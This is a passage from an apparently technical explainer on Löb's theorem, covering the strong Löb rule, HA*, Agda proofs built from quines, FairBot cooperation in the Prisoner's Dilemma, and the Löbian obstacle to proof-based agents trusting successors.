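| Strong Löb rule: (□P → P) → P | no | yes |
| Soundness schema: □P → P | no | no |
| Excluded middle: P or ¬P | yes | no |

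### What the strong rule adds

*Lewis and Brouwer Meet Strong Löb* (Visser and Litak, 2024) shows that the strong rule is equivalent to the Löb axiom plus the completeness principle. So in any logic with the Löb axiom, the two middle rows of the table, the completeness principle and the strong rule, either both hold or both fail. In what follows, □ can be any modality with necessitation and distributivity, including ▷.

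One direction takes four steps:

1. Assume □P → P.
2. By the completeness principle, □(□P → P).
3. By the Löb axiom, □P.
4. By the assumption, P.

For the other direction, the Löb axiom follows from the strong rule by necessitation and distributivity. The completeness principle takes a trick that Visser and Litak adapt from Dick de Jongh:

1. Assume P, and let Q be the statement "P and □P".
2. Q implies P, so □Q implies □P.
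3. Since we have assumed P, □Q therefore implies both P and □P, which is Q.
4. The strong rule for Q now gives Q, and hence □P.

Step 2 is the key step in the first derivation. In arithmetic, we can put a box in front of □P → P only if it is provable, but the completeness principle lets us do so when we have only assumed it. Nakano's delay rule plays the same role in typing the Y combinator.

The completeness principle also makes self-reference much simpler. Löb's sentence ψ solves the equation ψ ↔ (□ψ → P). In ordinary provability logic, the solution is □P → P, as one can check with the Löb axiom. Under the strong rule, □P → P is equivalent to P, so Löb's sentence is P. Visser and Litak prove more generally that if every r in a formula χ(r) stands under a □, then r ↔ χ(r) has the solution χ(⊤), where ⊤ is a statement that is always true. For Löb's equation, this gives □⊤ → P, which is also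 equivalent to P.

Such solutions are also unique, and uniqueness is another form of the strong rule. To see this, suppose □P → P and consider the equation r ↔ (P or □r). Both P and ⊤ solve it. If solutions are unique, P is equivalent to ⊤, so P holds. In ordinary provability logic, two solutions are guaranteed to be equivalent only if their equations are provable as well as true.

Under the strong rule, a formula without variables is equivalent either to ⊤ or to □ⁿ⊥ for some n. Bergwerf's model describes these same statements by a count, and implication between them follows the same rule here as in that model.

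### Why guarded logics are intuitionistic

Apply the strong rule to the contradiction ⊥:

(□⊥ → ⊥) → ⊥.

This is ¬¬□⊥. In classical logic a double negation cancels, so we get □⊥. Since ⊥ implies everything, distributivity then gives □P for every P. This makes the strong rule useless, because its premise □P → P is now equivalent to P.

In intuitionistic logic, ¬¬□⊥ doesn't imply □⊥. In the step-indexed model, for instance, ¬¬▷⊥ is valid but ▷⊥ isn't. Guarded logics can therefore keep the strong rule only by giving up excluded middle. They lose it for statements whose truth depends on the step index. An ordinary mathematical statement holds at every index or at none, so excluded middle can still hold for it.

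For provability, the collapse has a more familiar explanation. Suppose we add P → □P to Peano arithmetic as an axiom for every P, where □ still means provability in Peano arithmetic. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, the new axioms imply that it proves its own consistency. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem then implies that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. The extended theory can carry out this argument, so it proves the false statement that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent.

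Peano arithmetic does prove P → □P when P is a Σ₁ sentence. A Σ₁ sentence states that some number passes a check that always finishes, such as "this equation has a solution". If the sentence is true, a search finds the number, and the successful check can be written out as a proof in Peano arithmetic. Peano arithmetic proves that this works for every Σ₁ sentence. The sentence □P is Σ₁, because it states that some number codes a proof of P, so internal necessitation is a special case. The consistency statement ¬□⊥ isn't Σ₁. It states that no number codes a proof of ⊥, and no finite search could confirm that.

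### A theory that proves its own completeness

Heyting arithmetic (HA) has the axioms of Peano arithmetic but uses intuitionistic logic, so the collapse doesn't apply to it. In 1982 Albert Visser introduced HA*, which extends HA with the axiom A → □A for every sentence A. Here □ means provability in HA* itself, so the definition is self-referential.

Visser and Zoethout construct HA* without this circularity by translating sentences. Let □ mean provability in HA for now. The translation of A, written A′, leaves equations unchanged and passes through "and", "or" and "for some". The remaining two cases each receive an extra condition:

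- (A → B)′ is (A′ → B′) and □(A′ → B′).
- (for all x, A)′ is (for all x, A′) and □(for all x, A′).

HA* then proves A exactly when HA proves A′.

The completeness principle holds because HA proves A′ → □A′ for every A. Equations satisfy this because they are Σ₁. Statements built with "and", "or" or "for some" satisfy it if their parts do. For an implication or a "for all", the extra condition in A′ is that the first half is provable. By internal necessitation, the extra condition is provable too, so all of A′ is provable. A′ has a proof in HA exactly when A has a proof in HA*, so HA* proves that A implies its own provability.

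Every Σ₁ sentence is equivalent to its translation, so HA and HA* prove the same Σ₁ sentences. Since ⊥ is a Σ₁ sentence, HA* is consistent if HA is. The strong Löb rule can therefore hold for a provability predicate that is true of exactly the sentences with proofs in the theory.

A drawback of the strong rule is that it lets HA* prove ¬¬□⊥, and so disprove its own consistency statement. HA* doesn't prove □⊥, since that is a false Σ₁ sentence, but ¬¬□⊥ is also false of the ordinary natural numbers. Visser and Litak concede that HA* may not be philosophically convincing, but they value it as a tool for proving things about HA. For example, Visser used it to simplify Michael Beeson's proof that HA can't derive certain principles about the continuity of computable operations.

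Applying the same translation to Peano arithmetic produces a theory called PA*. Its provability predicate satisfies the strong rule and one more law:

□A → (B or (B → A)).

This extra law is a remnant of excluded middle in the original theory. Visser proved that the strong rule and this law together give the whole provability logic of PA*. The step-indexed model also satisfies the law. If ▷A holds at n, then A holds at every index below n, so B → A can fail at n only if B holds at n. Every law of provability in PA* is therefore also a law of ▷ in that model. The converse fails. Given any two downward-closed sets of numbers, one contains the other, so the model satisfies "A → B or B → A", which isn't a law of PA*.

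### Why HA* has extra laws

One might expect the provability logic of HA* to be exactly the logic of the strong rule, meaning intuitionistic logic with necessitation, distributivity and (□P → P) → P. Mojtaba Mojtahedi pointed out that it is larger. HA* also satisfies

□(□⊥ → (¬A → (B or C))) → □(□⊥ → ((¬A → B) or (¬A → C))).

Suppose HA* proves that, given □⊥, ¬A implies "B or C". Then it also proves that, given □⊥, either ¬A implies B or ¬A implies C. Intuitionistic logic doesn't allow this step in general, since which of B and C holds might depend on how ¬A comes to be true. This law reflects which disjunctions constructive arithmetic can prove. Assuming □⊥, everything is provable, so the extra conditions in the translation hold automatically, leaving HA with □⊥ as an added axiom.

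HA also has extra laws about disjunction. One of them, Leivant's principle, is □(A or B) → □(A or □B). Peano arithmetic doesn't have this law, even though it proves everything that HA proves. A provability logic describes what a theory proves about its own proofs, so extending the theory also changes the meaning of □.

*The Σ1-Provability Logic of HA* (2018) determines the provability logic of HA* when the propositional letters stand only for Σ₁ sentences. The logic for arbitrary sentences was still unknown when Visser and Zoethout wrote.

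### Slow provability

Visser and Zoethout instead looked for a theory whose provability logic is exactly the logic of the strong rule. Solovay's method for Peano arithmetic takes a Kripke model in which a proposed law fails and imitates it with arithmetical sentences, using provability to represent the relation between worlds. Models of intuitionistic modal logic have two relations, one for implication and one for □. In the step-indexed model, for instance, the truth of an implication at n depends on all indices up to n, while the truth of ▷A at n depends only on smaller ones. A Solovay-style proof therefore needs two notions of provability.

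Slow provability, which Sy Friedman, Michael Rathjen and Andreas Weiermann introduced in 2013, supplies the second one. It starts from a computable function F. For each particular number n, HA proves that F(n) has a value, but F grows so fast that HA can't prove the general statement "F(n) has a value for every n". A slow proof may freely use a weak basic set of HA's axioms, but it may use any other axiom of HA only if F has a value at that axiom's code number.

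F in fact has a value for every input, so this condition excludes no axiom. Slow and ordinary proofs therefore establish the same theorems, but HA can't prove that they do. In particular, it can't prove that if ⊥ has an ordinary proof, then ⊥ has a slow proof.

Visser and Zoethout repeated the translation that produced HA*, but with slow provability in the extra conditions. The resulting theory contains HA and proves that every sentence implies its own slow provability, and therefore its ordinary provability. So the completeness principle and the strong rule hold for its ordinary provability predicate. Using slow provability for the second relation, Visser and Zoethout could imitate every finite model of the strong rule. Any law that isn't a consequence of the rule fails in such a model, so it also fails for some choice of arithmetical sentences. The theory's provability logic is therefore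 exactly the logic of the strong rule.

They also found a second match, which keeps HA* and changes the predicate. A fast proof may use Rohit Parikh's rule, which infers A once □A has been proved. In HA*, the rule adds no new theorems but can make proofs much shorter. The laws of fast provability in HA* are again exactly those of the strong rule. So two definitions of provability can pick out the same theorems and still have different logics.

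### A common source for both modalities

These results show that a provability predicate can satisfy the laws of ▷, but not why Löb's pattern appears in both arithmetic and guarded recursion. Sridhar Ramesh's 2023 dissertation, *Introspective Theories and Geminal Categories*, derives both cases from one structure.

The structure is a category, which consists of objects and arrows that can be composed. For a logic, the objects can be propositions and the arrows proofs of one proposition from another. For a programming language, the objects are types and the arrows are programs. nLab, an online reference on category theory, describes an introspective theory very roughly as a category with an internal version of itself. In arithmetic, the internal version consists of the code numbers of sentences and proofs, together with the operations on them that arithmetic can define.

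Given such an internal version, we can define □A as the object whose elements are the coded proofs of A. Ramesh derives Löb's theorem for this □ rather than assuming it. Ikeda (2026) states in *Gödel coding on fibrations and geminal categories* that the framework covers the categories that arise from logical theories, the Kripke models of provability logic, and the topos of trees.

Ramesh's original proof is intricate, and Ikeda's thesis gives a simpler one for pre-geminal categories. These have a way of coding whatever is in the category, and a way, within the category, of turning a code into a code for that code. The two correspond to necessitation and internal necessitation. Löb's theorem then takes this form: for every arrow f from □A to A, there is an element a of A with

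f(code of a) = a.

In guarded recursion the corresponding equation is f (next a) = a, where a is löb f.

Ikeda's proof uses self-reference twice:

1. The first use finds an object B that is isomorphic to the object of codes for arrows from B to A. Read as logic, this is B ↔ □(B → A), a variant of Löb's sentence. It also resembles Nakano's recursive type X = ▷X → A.
2. The second use applies coded arrows from B to A to their own codes, much as the Y combinator applies x to x, and produces the element a.

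The first step needs no extra construction in a guarded type system, because the system already has recursive types. In Ramesh's setting, the object B has to come from the coding itself.

This proves the theorem but not the Löb axiom, which is a statement inside the category. Ikeda obtains a counterpart of the axiom by repeating the proof in the internal version, just as Löb repeated his informal argument inside S. This requires the internal version to have an internal version of its own, which geminal categories guarantee by satisfying one more equation. Ramesh proved that the internal version of a geminal category is also geminal, so the construction can be repeated indefinitely. Ikeda's result holds for every geminal category, including those without function types.

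### Code and delayed values

The equation f(code of a) = a can also be read as a statement about programs. Like Gross and colleagues, Kavvos reads □A as the type of code for programs of type A. A function f : □A → A then describes a program that may inspect its own text, and Löb's theorem supplies the finished program a. For example, if f returns the length of the code it is given, a computes the length of its own code. Kavvos calls this intensional recursion, because the result can depend on how a program is written as well as on what it computes. The Löb axiom turns code for such an f into code for the finished program.

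An ordinary recursive definition receives the value of the finished program, and a guarded definition receives that value one step later, but neither has access to the program's text. For example, a guarded definition of a stream can put a number in front of the delayed stream, but it can't count the symbols in the stream's definition.

This reading also explains the logical difference between the two modalities, which is that the completeness principle holds for ▷ (P → ▷P) but not for □ (P → □P). We can delay any value by waiting before we use it. But a program that receives a function as input can call it without being able to recover its source code, so there is no general operation from A to □A. When we have written a complete program ourselves, we do have its source code, and this case corresponds to necessitation.

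### Removing the modality

Neither modality allows general elimination, since a system that proved □P → P or ▷P → P for every P would prove everything.

The two cases differ in whether the implication is true. For Peano arithmetic, every instance of □P → P is true, so we can add them all as axioms. Löb's theorem doesn't make the enlarged theory inconsistent, because □ still refers to proofs in Peano arithmetic. We can't do the same with ▷P → P, because the instance ▷⊥ → ⊥ fails at every index, and a logic with the strong rule disproves it. HA* likewise disproves the corresponding statement about its own proofs.

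Both modalities allow a weaker kind of elimination, for statements already proved. For ▷, if ▷P is valid, then so is P. Parikh's rule does the same for provability, and it is safe in any theory T whose Σ₁ theorems are all true, because if T proves □P, then □P is true, so T proves P. But T can't prove in general that the rule is safe. If it could, it would prove □□⊥ → □⊥, the statement that if T proves its own inconsistency, then T is inconsistent. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove the false statement □⊥. The guarded version, ▷▷⊥ → ▷⊥, fails for the same reason, since the strong rule would then give ▷⊥.

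## How is Löb's theorem proved with self-quoting programs in Agda?

Löb's proof in arithmetic represents sentences and proofs by code numbers. A programming language can use source code instead, and the sentence "if this sentence is provable, then X" becomes a type that refers to its own source code. In *Löb's Theorem*, Gross, Gallagher and Fallenstein use this idea to prove the theorem in Agda for three small languages, assuming less each time. Gross writes in the project's code repository, *lob*, that the quine-based version began at a June 2015 workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation.

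### Source code as data

A syntax tree represents the structure of source code. The tree for f x, for example, has a node for function application with two branches, one for f and one for x. In Agda, a programmer can define a type that contains only the trees of well-typed programs, because the application node can combine a function of type A → B only with an input of type A.

Two languages are involved. Agda is the meta level, and the small language that the trees represent is the object level. We write Tree X for the Agda type of syntax trees of object-level programs of type X. By the Curry–Howard correspondence, such a tree is a proof of X in the object language. The object language also has its own type □X of syntax trees, so its programs can work with source code. A program of type □X → X is then an interpreter for programs of type X. Löb's theorem is then an Agda function of type

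Tree (□X → X) → Tree X.

Gross and colleagues show that the object language is consistent by interpreting it in Agda. We write ⟦X⟧ for the Agda type that X stands for, and ⟦t⟧ for the value of the program t. ⟦□X⟧ is Tree X, and ⟦⊥⟧ is Agda's empty type. A tree t of type Tree ⊥ would make ⟦t⟧ an element of the empty type, so no such tree exists.

### From a quine to Löb's sentence

A quine is a program that prints its own source code. A Python program could cheat by opening its own file. Otherwise, it can use a template:

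```
T = 'T = %s\nprint(T %% repr(T))'
print(T % repr(T))
```

The first line stores a template with a hole, written %s. The function repr puts quotation marks around a text, so T % repr(T) fills the hole in T with a quoted copy of T. (Inside the template, \n stands for a line break and %% for a single %.) The program prints the result, which is the text of both its lines.

Löb's sentence applies the same trick to types. Suppose □ takes the text of a type and returns the type of syntax trees for its programs. Define

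φ = □(T % repr(T)) → X,

and choose the template T so that the text T % repr(T) is itself a definition of φ. Then φ means "if φ is provable, then X". The diagonal lemma does the same with numbers when it replaces the variable in formula number k with k.

The definition of φ terminates because □ needs only the text. Replacing "provable" with "true" gives the paradoxical version, which never terminates because it has to evaluate the text.

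### Löb's theorem as a built-in rule

The first language has two ways to form types, A → B and □A, and only one way to form programs. The constructor Löb turns a tree t of type □X → X into a tree Löb t of type X. Its interpretation is

⟦Löb t⟧ = ⟦t⟧ (Löb t).

The types fit because ⟦t⟧ is a function from Tree X to ⟦X⟧, and Löb t is an element of Tree X. The equation resembles fix f = f (fix f), but here the function receives finished source code, which doesn't have to be run first. The interpretation calls itself only on t, which is smaller than Löb t, so it passes Agda's termination check. The whole development takes twelve lines.

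These lines show that Löb's rule is safe to add to a richer language that has a "local" interpretation, meaning that the interpretation of each construct depends on the interpretations of its parts but not on how those parts were built. An interpretation that treated functions with input type ⊥ as a special case, for example, would not be local. The lines don't derive Löb's theorem, since the rule is built in. The language they define contains no programs, because the rule needs an existing program to start from.

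Suppose we add an interpreter, interp, a program of type □X → X that evaluates any tree it receives. Then ⟦Löb interp⟧ = ⟦interp⟧ (Löb interp) = ⟦Löb interp⟧, so the evaluation never finishes. Agda rejects the definition because interpreting interp requires interpreting trees that are not parts of it.

### Consistency, incompleteness and interpreters

Gross and colleagues then add a type ⊤ with one program and a type ⊥ with none. Three corollaries follow almost immediately:

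- **Consistency:** No program has type ⊥, by the argument about ⟦t⟧ above.
- **Incompleteness:** The language contains no proof of its own consistency, because Löb would turn a program of type □⊥ → ⊥ into one of type ⊥.
- **No self-interpreter:** A self-interpreter would provide a program of type □X → X for every X. For X = ⊥, this is the program that the second corollary rules out.

The first corollary is proved in Agda, and the second shows that this proof can't be reproduced in the object language. A proof tool used to reason about its own syntax therefore can't represent every valid proof about that syntax.

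The third corollary depends only on the interpreter's type. Even a program that ignores the source code it receives can have type □X → X only if some program has type X.

### Deriving the theorem from a quine

The second language has self-referential types instead of a rule for Löb's theorem. If F is a type with a hole for source code, Quine F is a type equivalent to F with the hole filled by the source code of Quine F. The language supplies the self-reference, as in the Python program that opens its own file.

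Let f be a program of type □X → X, and let H be the quine for "□(…) → X". The language then provides two conversions:

- fromH : H → (□H → X)
- toH : (□H → X) → H

Writing ⌜t⌝ for the quotation of t, we can construct a program of type X:

1. Take any v : □H, the source code of a program of type H.
2. Apply the quoted conversion ⌜fromH⌝ to v. This gives source code of type □(□H → X).
3. Quote v, which gives a value of type □□H.
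4. Apply the code from step 2 to the code from step 3. This gives source code of type □X, so steps 1 to 4 define a function g : □H → □X.
5. Compose g with f to get f ∘ g : □H → X.
6. Let h = toH (f ∘ g), which has type H.
7. Quote h, which gives ⌜h⌝ : □H.
8. The program fromH h ⌜h⌝ has type X.

The type H corresponds to Löb's sentence ψ, and the steps follow his proof. When the finished program runs, g receives ⌜h⌝ and builds the source code of fromH h ⌜h⌝, which is the finished program itself. It then passes this code to f. The value of the finished program, which we call Löb f, is therefore ⟦f⟧ (Löb f). This equation was a definition in the first language, but here it follows from the construction.

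The development takes about a hundred lines. Besides the quine, it builds in the three derivability conditions as assumptions. Necessitation is quoting a finished program, distributivity is applying quoted functions to quoted inputs, and internal necessitation is quoting a variable that already stands for source code. Each takes about a line to justify in the interpretation. For distributivity, that line joins two trees under an application node.

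In arithmetic, most of the work is in proving these conditions. In *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic*, Saitou and Noguchi (2026) prove them in the proof assistant Lean for theories that contain IΣ₁, a fragment of Peano arithmetic with induction only for Σ₁ formulas. They first derive Löb's theorem from the conditions and the diagonal lemma, as in the eight steps above. Then they construct an actual provability predicate and show that it satisfies the conditions.

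Saitou and Noguchi reason about an arbitrary model of IΣ₁ rather than writing out the required formal proofs directly, which would have meant working in a formal system inside a formal system inside Lean. This is enough because, by the completeness theorem of first-order logic, any statement that holds in every model of a theory is provable in that theory.

Agda can handle this harder task too. *Auto formalisation of Chaitin and of the surprise incompleteness Theorem* (2026) gives a second Agda proof of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, without assuming any unproved axioms. Its main result is a program that turns any derivation of the system's consistency into a derivation of 0 = 1.

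### Building the quine from quotation

The third language has no built-in quines, so it constructs them from a function that adds a level of quotation, like Python's repr. Giving the template a type is difficult because Agda requires an exact type for both the template and the text that fills its hole, while in Python both are strings.

The template is a syntax tree for a type with a hole. Its own quotation has to fit into that hole, so the hole must accept a syntax tree for a type with a hole. The template's type must then specify what this second hole accepts, which is again a syntax tree for a type with a hole, and so on. The template's type would be infinite if written out in full.

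Arithmetic avoids the problem because every code is a number. We can substitute any number into any formula and check later whether the number codes something sensible. Gross and colleagues keep the types but hide the part that causes trouble in a box, which is a pair consisting of a description of a hole and a type with a hole of that description. All boxes have the same type, whatever they contain, so the template's hole can accept a box.

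To use the box, the program has to open it and check that the hole is of the expected kind. If it is, the program returns the type inside. Otherwise it returns an arbitrary dummy type. The construction always puts the right kind of template into the box, so it never uses the dummy, but Agda requires a result for both cases.

This proof of Löb's theorem needs only a dependent type theory with pairs, functions, typed syntax trees for all of these, a way to compare descriptions of holes, and the quotation function. Quotation and the types of syntax trees are still built in. Gross and colleagues left constructing them inside the object language from ordinary inductive data types for future work.

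### Why Fω can have a self-interpreter

Computability theory has an older argument against self-interpreters. Suppose u is a total computable function that runs every total computable function from its code, so that u(code of f, x) = f(x). Then p(x) = u(x, x) + 1 is also total and computable. If c is the code of p, then p(c) = u(c, c) + 1 = p(c) + 1, which is impossible.

*Breaking Through the Normalization Barrier* (Brown and Palsberg, 2016) presents a self-interpreter for Fω, a typed language in which all programs terminate. The self-interpreter takes a typed representation of a program and returns the program. Programmers had long assumed that the argument using p ruled out self-interpreters for every such language. But the definition of p uses x both as the code of a function and as that function's input, and the type system of Fω can reject this.

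This doesn't contradict the Agda result, because Löb's theorem does not hold for Brown and Palsberg's representation. Gross and colleagues explain in a footnote that this representation has no separate syntax for types and uses the types of the surrounding language instead. If we try to add the Löb constructor to such a representation, there are two options:

- We can give it the type □(□X → X) → □X. Then □ occurs in its own definition in a position that Agda forbids.
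- We can give it the type □(X → X) → □X. Interpreting it would then require the operator fix, which is inconsistent.

*A Brown-Palsberg self-interpreter for Gödel's System T* (Andrej Bauer, 2016) shows that Brown and Palsberg's definition of a self-interpreter is easy to satisfy. Practically any total language with numbers and pairs has one. Bauer calls his construction an abuse of the definition because it lacks the good structural properties of Brown and Palsberg's interpreter, and he asks for a better definition.

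In *The Normalization Barrier Revisited*, Ding and Zhang (2024) consider interpreters that work more like those of everyday languages. Such an interpreter takes any program as a number, checks its type, and returns either the coded result or an error. The input always has the same type, so the type system can no longer block the use of x in both roles. The old argument works again, as long as the language can combine the codes of a function and its input into the code of the application. Fω therefore can't have an interpreter of this kind.

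### FairBot

The corollaries so far concern what a language can't do, but Löb's theorem can also help two programs cooperate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two suspects each choose whether to stay silent (cooperate) or betray the other (defect). If both cooperate, each gets one year in prison, and if both defect, each gets two. If only one defects, the defector goes free and the other gets three years. Each suspect saves a year by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

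Suppose the players are programs that can read each other's source code. If a program cooperates only with exact copies of itself, adding a comment to one copy makes both defect. A more flexible program, FairBot, cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. If the proof system proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit FairBot, because it cooperates only with programs that cooperate with it.

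FairBot cooperates with itself, even though each copy's move depends on what it can prove about the other's. Let P be "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". If P has a proof, FairBot finds it and cooperates, so □P → P follows from FairBot's code. By Löb's theorem, P is provable.

The opponent doesn't have to be a copy. Let A mean that the first program cooperates with the second, and B that the second cooperates with the first. Suppose we can prove □B → A and □A → B from the two programs' code. Gross and colleagues derive both A and B in Agda, using a language that has Löb's theorem as an axiom:

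1. Assume □A. By internal necessitation, □□A.
2. Since □A → B is provable, necessitation and distributivity give □B.
3. By □B → A, we get A. This shows □A → A.
4. By Löb's theorem, A. Exchanging the roles of A and B gives B.

In the more general encoding, a player takes its own source code and its opponent's, and returns the proposition that it cooperates. This proposition may be true even if no program has searched for its proof, but an actual player has to stop searching at some point.

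### Bounded proof search

In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) limits FairBot to considering proofs of at most k characters. For tiny k, it defects against everyone, since even the proof that an unconditional cooperator cooperates is too long. For large k, it cooperates with itself, though almost everyone expects it to reach its limit without finding a proof and defect. Critch reports that all of the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he had seen answer without hints got this wrong at first.

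Write □ₙP for "P has a proof of at most n characters". Let p(k) be a statement about a number k, and f an increasing computable function. The bounded version of Löb's theorem is:

If S proves □_f(k) p(k) → p(k) for every k above some threshold, then S proves p(k) for every k above some possibly larger threshold.

The function f can't grow too slowly. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) requires f(k) to eventually stay above some fixed multiple of log k. Writing down k takes about log k characters, so no proof that mentions k can be much shorter. The paper also assumes that the work of expanding and checking a proof grows only in proportion to the proof's length.

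For FairBot, let p(k) mean that FairBot with limit k cooperates with itself, and let f(k) = k. If a proof of p(k) fits within k characters, the search finds it and FairBot cooperates, so the premise holds. The theorem then gives a single proof that covers every large k. Applying it to a particular k adds little more than the characters needed to write k, so the proof of p(k) fits within the limit and the search finds it.

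The same theorem can produce mutual defection. Critch and colleagues consider a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. When it plays against itself, a proof that it defects would make it defect, so the bounded theorem applies to the statement "this program defects against itself". For large k, both copies find the proof and defect, even though the program seems kinder than FairBot and never exploits an opponent.

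A search through all texts in alphabetical order takes time exponential in the length of the proof. The order doesn't matter for the theorem, though, and two FairBots that tried the right proof first would cooperate almost immediately. Critch and colleagues conjectured that FairBot with a practical proof search could cooperate with itself on an ordinary computer, but they left the question open.

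### Can the proof refer to itself?

Critch and colleagues also asked for a more intuitive proof of Löb's theorem, one without the sentence "if this sentence is provable, then C". They suggested making the proof refer to itself:

1. This is a proof of C.
2. So C is provable.
3. By assumption, if C is provable, then C.
4. So C.

They compare this to a document that two institutions sign after inspecting each other's policies. The document predicts that both will cooperate and cites the inspection records as evidence. If each institution's policy is to cooperate once it knows the other will, reading the document makes both cooperate.

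In November 2022, Critch put the question to a wider audience in the post *Open technical problem*. He argued that the new proof would be easier to understand because people are more used to documents that refer to themselves than to sentences that do. He pointed out that Löb's theorem lets us construct self-referential proofs, so the challenge was to prove the theorem this way without first using the usual proof. A related post, *Löb's Lemma*, looks for an easier approach and uses the deduction theorem (assume A, prove B, conclude A → B) to avoid some of the nested notation.

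The Agda proof from a quine doesn't meet Critch's challenge, because the type H is the sentence he wanted to avoid. Sceptics doubted that anything simpler was possible, because Step 1 can't contain a full copy of the proof without making the proof longer than itself. Step 1 has to describe the proof indirectly, as a quine does with its template, and constructing that description is the main part of proving Löb's theorem. *Intensionality, Intensional Recursion, and the Gödel-Löb axiom* (2017) supports this view by showing that the Löb axiom is the type of Kleene's second recursion theorem, which guarantees that we can write programs that use their own source code. Assuming that proofs can refer to themselves in this way would therefore assume Löb's theorem.

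The third Agda encoding also suggests why the usual proof starts with a self-referential sentence. To build the self-referential type, the program needs a dummy type to return if the box contains the wrong kind of template, and any type will do. Building a self-referential proof of C in the same way would require a dummy proof of C, which is what we are trying to find. The Agda proof instead builds the self-referential type first and uses it to build the self-referential program.

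This doesn't rule out other constructions. Critch expected a solution to need most of the usual machinery, plus more to let the proof check itself, but he thought it would still help people who find the self-referential sentence confusing. He estimated that a solution would take him about three months.

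## Why can a proof-based agent not trust an equal successor?

To approve a successor that uses the same formal system, a proof-based agent needs the soundness schema for that system, but Löb's theorem prevents the agent from proving this schema in general.

### The model

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, a 2013 draft for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They study agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, which in turn approve others, like a tile that repeats across a floor. The successor can be a new machine or the same machine after it rewrites its own program. *Seeking Collaborators*, a 2024 project description, says that a set of properties tiles if agents with those properties will never modify them away; for AI safety, the properties of interest are safeguards.

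In the model, an agent has a goal G and a formal system T that contains Peano arithmetic. It performs an action b only after proving b → G in T, where b also stands for the statement that the action takes place. The agent accepts any action that provably achieves the goal and doesn't look for the best one. One possible action is to build a successor with the same goal, formal system and rule for acting.

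The parent can read the successor's program, but it can't predict what the successor will do. If it could predict every action, the successor would be no smarter than the parent, and there would be little point in building it. The parent may therefore prove general statements about all the successor's actions, but it may not examine the actions one at a time. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this requirement the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge.

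### The derivation

To approve the successor, the parent tries to prove that any action b the successor performs will achieve the goal. The symbol □ means provability in T.

1. b → □(b → G). The successor performs b only if it has proved b → G.
2. □(b → G) → (b → G), by the **soundness schema**.
3. b → (b → G), from lines 1 and 2.
4. b → G, from line 3.

If the parent can also show that no harm follows when the successor does nothing, it can approve the successor.

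Line 1 follows from the successor's program, and lines 3 and 4 are elementary logic. Line 2 creates the problem known as the Löbian obstacle. By Löb's theorem, T proves line 2 only if T already proves b → G. The parent would therefore need a separate proof for every action the successor might take, which the Vingean principle rules out.

We can't remove the obstacle by adding line 2 to T as an axiom for every b, with □ now referring to the enlarged system. Löb's theorem would then give b → G for every b, so the agent's rule would permit every action, including harmful ones.

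The agent has no such difficulty with its own actions. Once it has proved b → G, it can use that result without line 2. It can also use a proof that another machine sends it, because it can check the proof first. The difficulty arises only when the agent has to rely on proofs it hasn't seen. So it may be willing to take an action itself but unable to approve a machine that would take the same action for the same reason.

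### Ever weaker successors

The parent could use a stronger system than its successor. Let T+1 be T together with the soundness schema for T. A parent that uses T+1 can prove line 2 for a successor that uses T. But that successor can approve only agents that use an even weaker system. If the first agent uses T+n, the chain reaches T after n generations.

Starting with a stronger system doesn't help. The system T+ω contains the soundness schema for every T+n with n finite, but a successor must use one particular T+n, so the chain of successors still ends after finitely many steps. The same happens with larger ordinals, since every descending sequence of ordinals is finite.

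Each generation can also prove less than the one before. In the hydra game, for example, a player cuts heads off a branching monster that grows new ones after each cut, and the player always wins eventually. For each particular height, Peano arithmetic proves that the player beats every hydra of that height, but it doesn't prove this for all heights at once. Adding Peano arithmetic's own soundness schema gives a theory that proves the result for all heights.

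### Chains without an end

Suppose instead that we number the systems upwards in an endless sequence, where each proves the next one sound. Let Tₙ be Peano arithmetic plus □ₙ₊₁P → P for every P, where □ₙ₊₁ means provability in Tₙ₊₁. Each definition depends on the next, but Stiennon's *Recursively-Defined Logical Theories Are Well-Defined* reports a proof by Will Sawin and Benja Fallenstein that exactly one sequence of theories fits this kind of definition.

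The theories are inconsistent. T₀ proves that any proof in T₀ becomes a proof in T₁ if we raise every index by one, so T₀ proves □₀⊥ → □₁⊥. It also has the axiom □₁⊥ → ⊥, so it proves its own consistency, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it is inconsistent.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff repaired this by adding a condition to the axiom:

ψ(n) → (□ₙ₊₁P → P),

where ψ(n) means that n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. For any particular n, Peano arithmetic can check ψ(n) by direct calculation, so Tₙ still proves Tₙ₊₁ sound. But "ψ(n) for every n" is the consistency of ZFC, which Peano arithmetic can't prove. T₀ therefore can't show that raising the indices always works. The cost is that T₀ proves that ψ(n) fails for some n, since otherwise the old argument would go through. In other words, T₀ is consistent but proves that ZFC is inconsistent.

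A weaker axiom avoids this false theorem. Fallenstein, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, describes joint work with Paul Christiano that uses

ψ(n) → "Tₙ₊₁ is consistent".

If ZFC is consistent, all these theories are sound. The proof that T₀ is consistent uses the fact that ZFC proves "if ZFC is inconsistent, then T₀ is consistent." To prove this in ZFC, suppose ZFC is inconsistent, and let n be the smallest number for which ψ(n) fails. The extra axiom of Tₙ then has no effect, so Tₙ is equivalent to Peano arithmetic. Tₙ₋₁ adds to Peano arithmetic only the statement that Peano arithmetic is consistent, Tₙ₋₂ adds only the statement that Tₙ₋₁ is consistent, and so on down to T₀. ZFC proves that all of these theories are consistent. Now suppose T₀ were inconsistent. ZFC would prove that it is, and would therefore prove its own consistency.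 By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, ZFC cannot do this if it is consistent, so T₀ is consistent. The other theories are then consistent as well, because an inconsistent Tₙ₊₁ would make Tₙ inconsistent.

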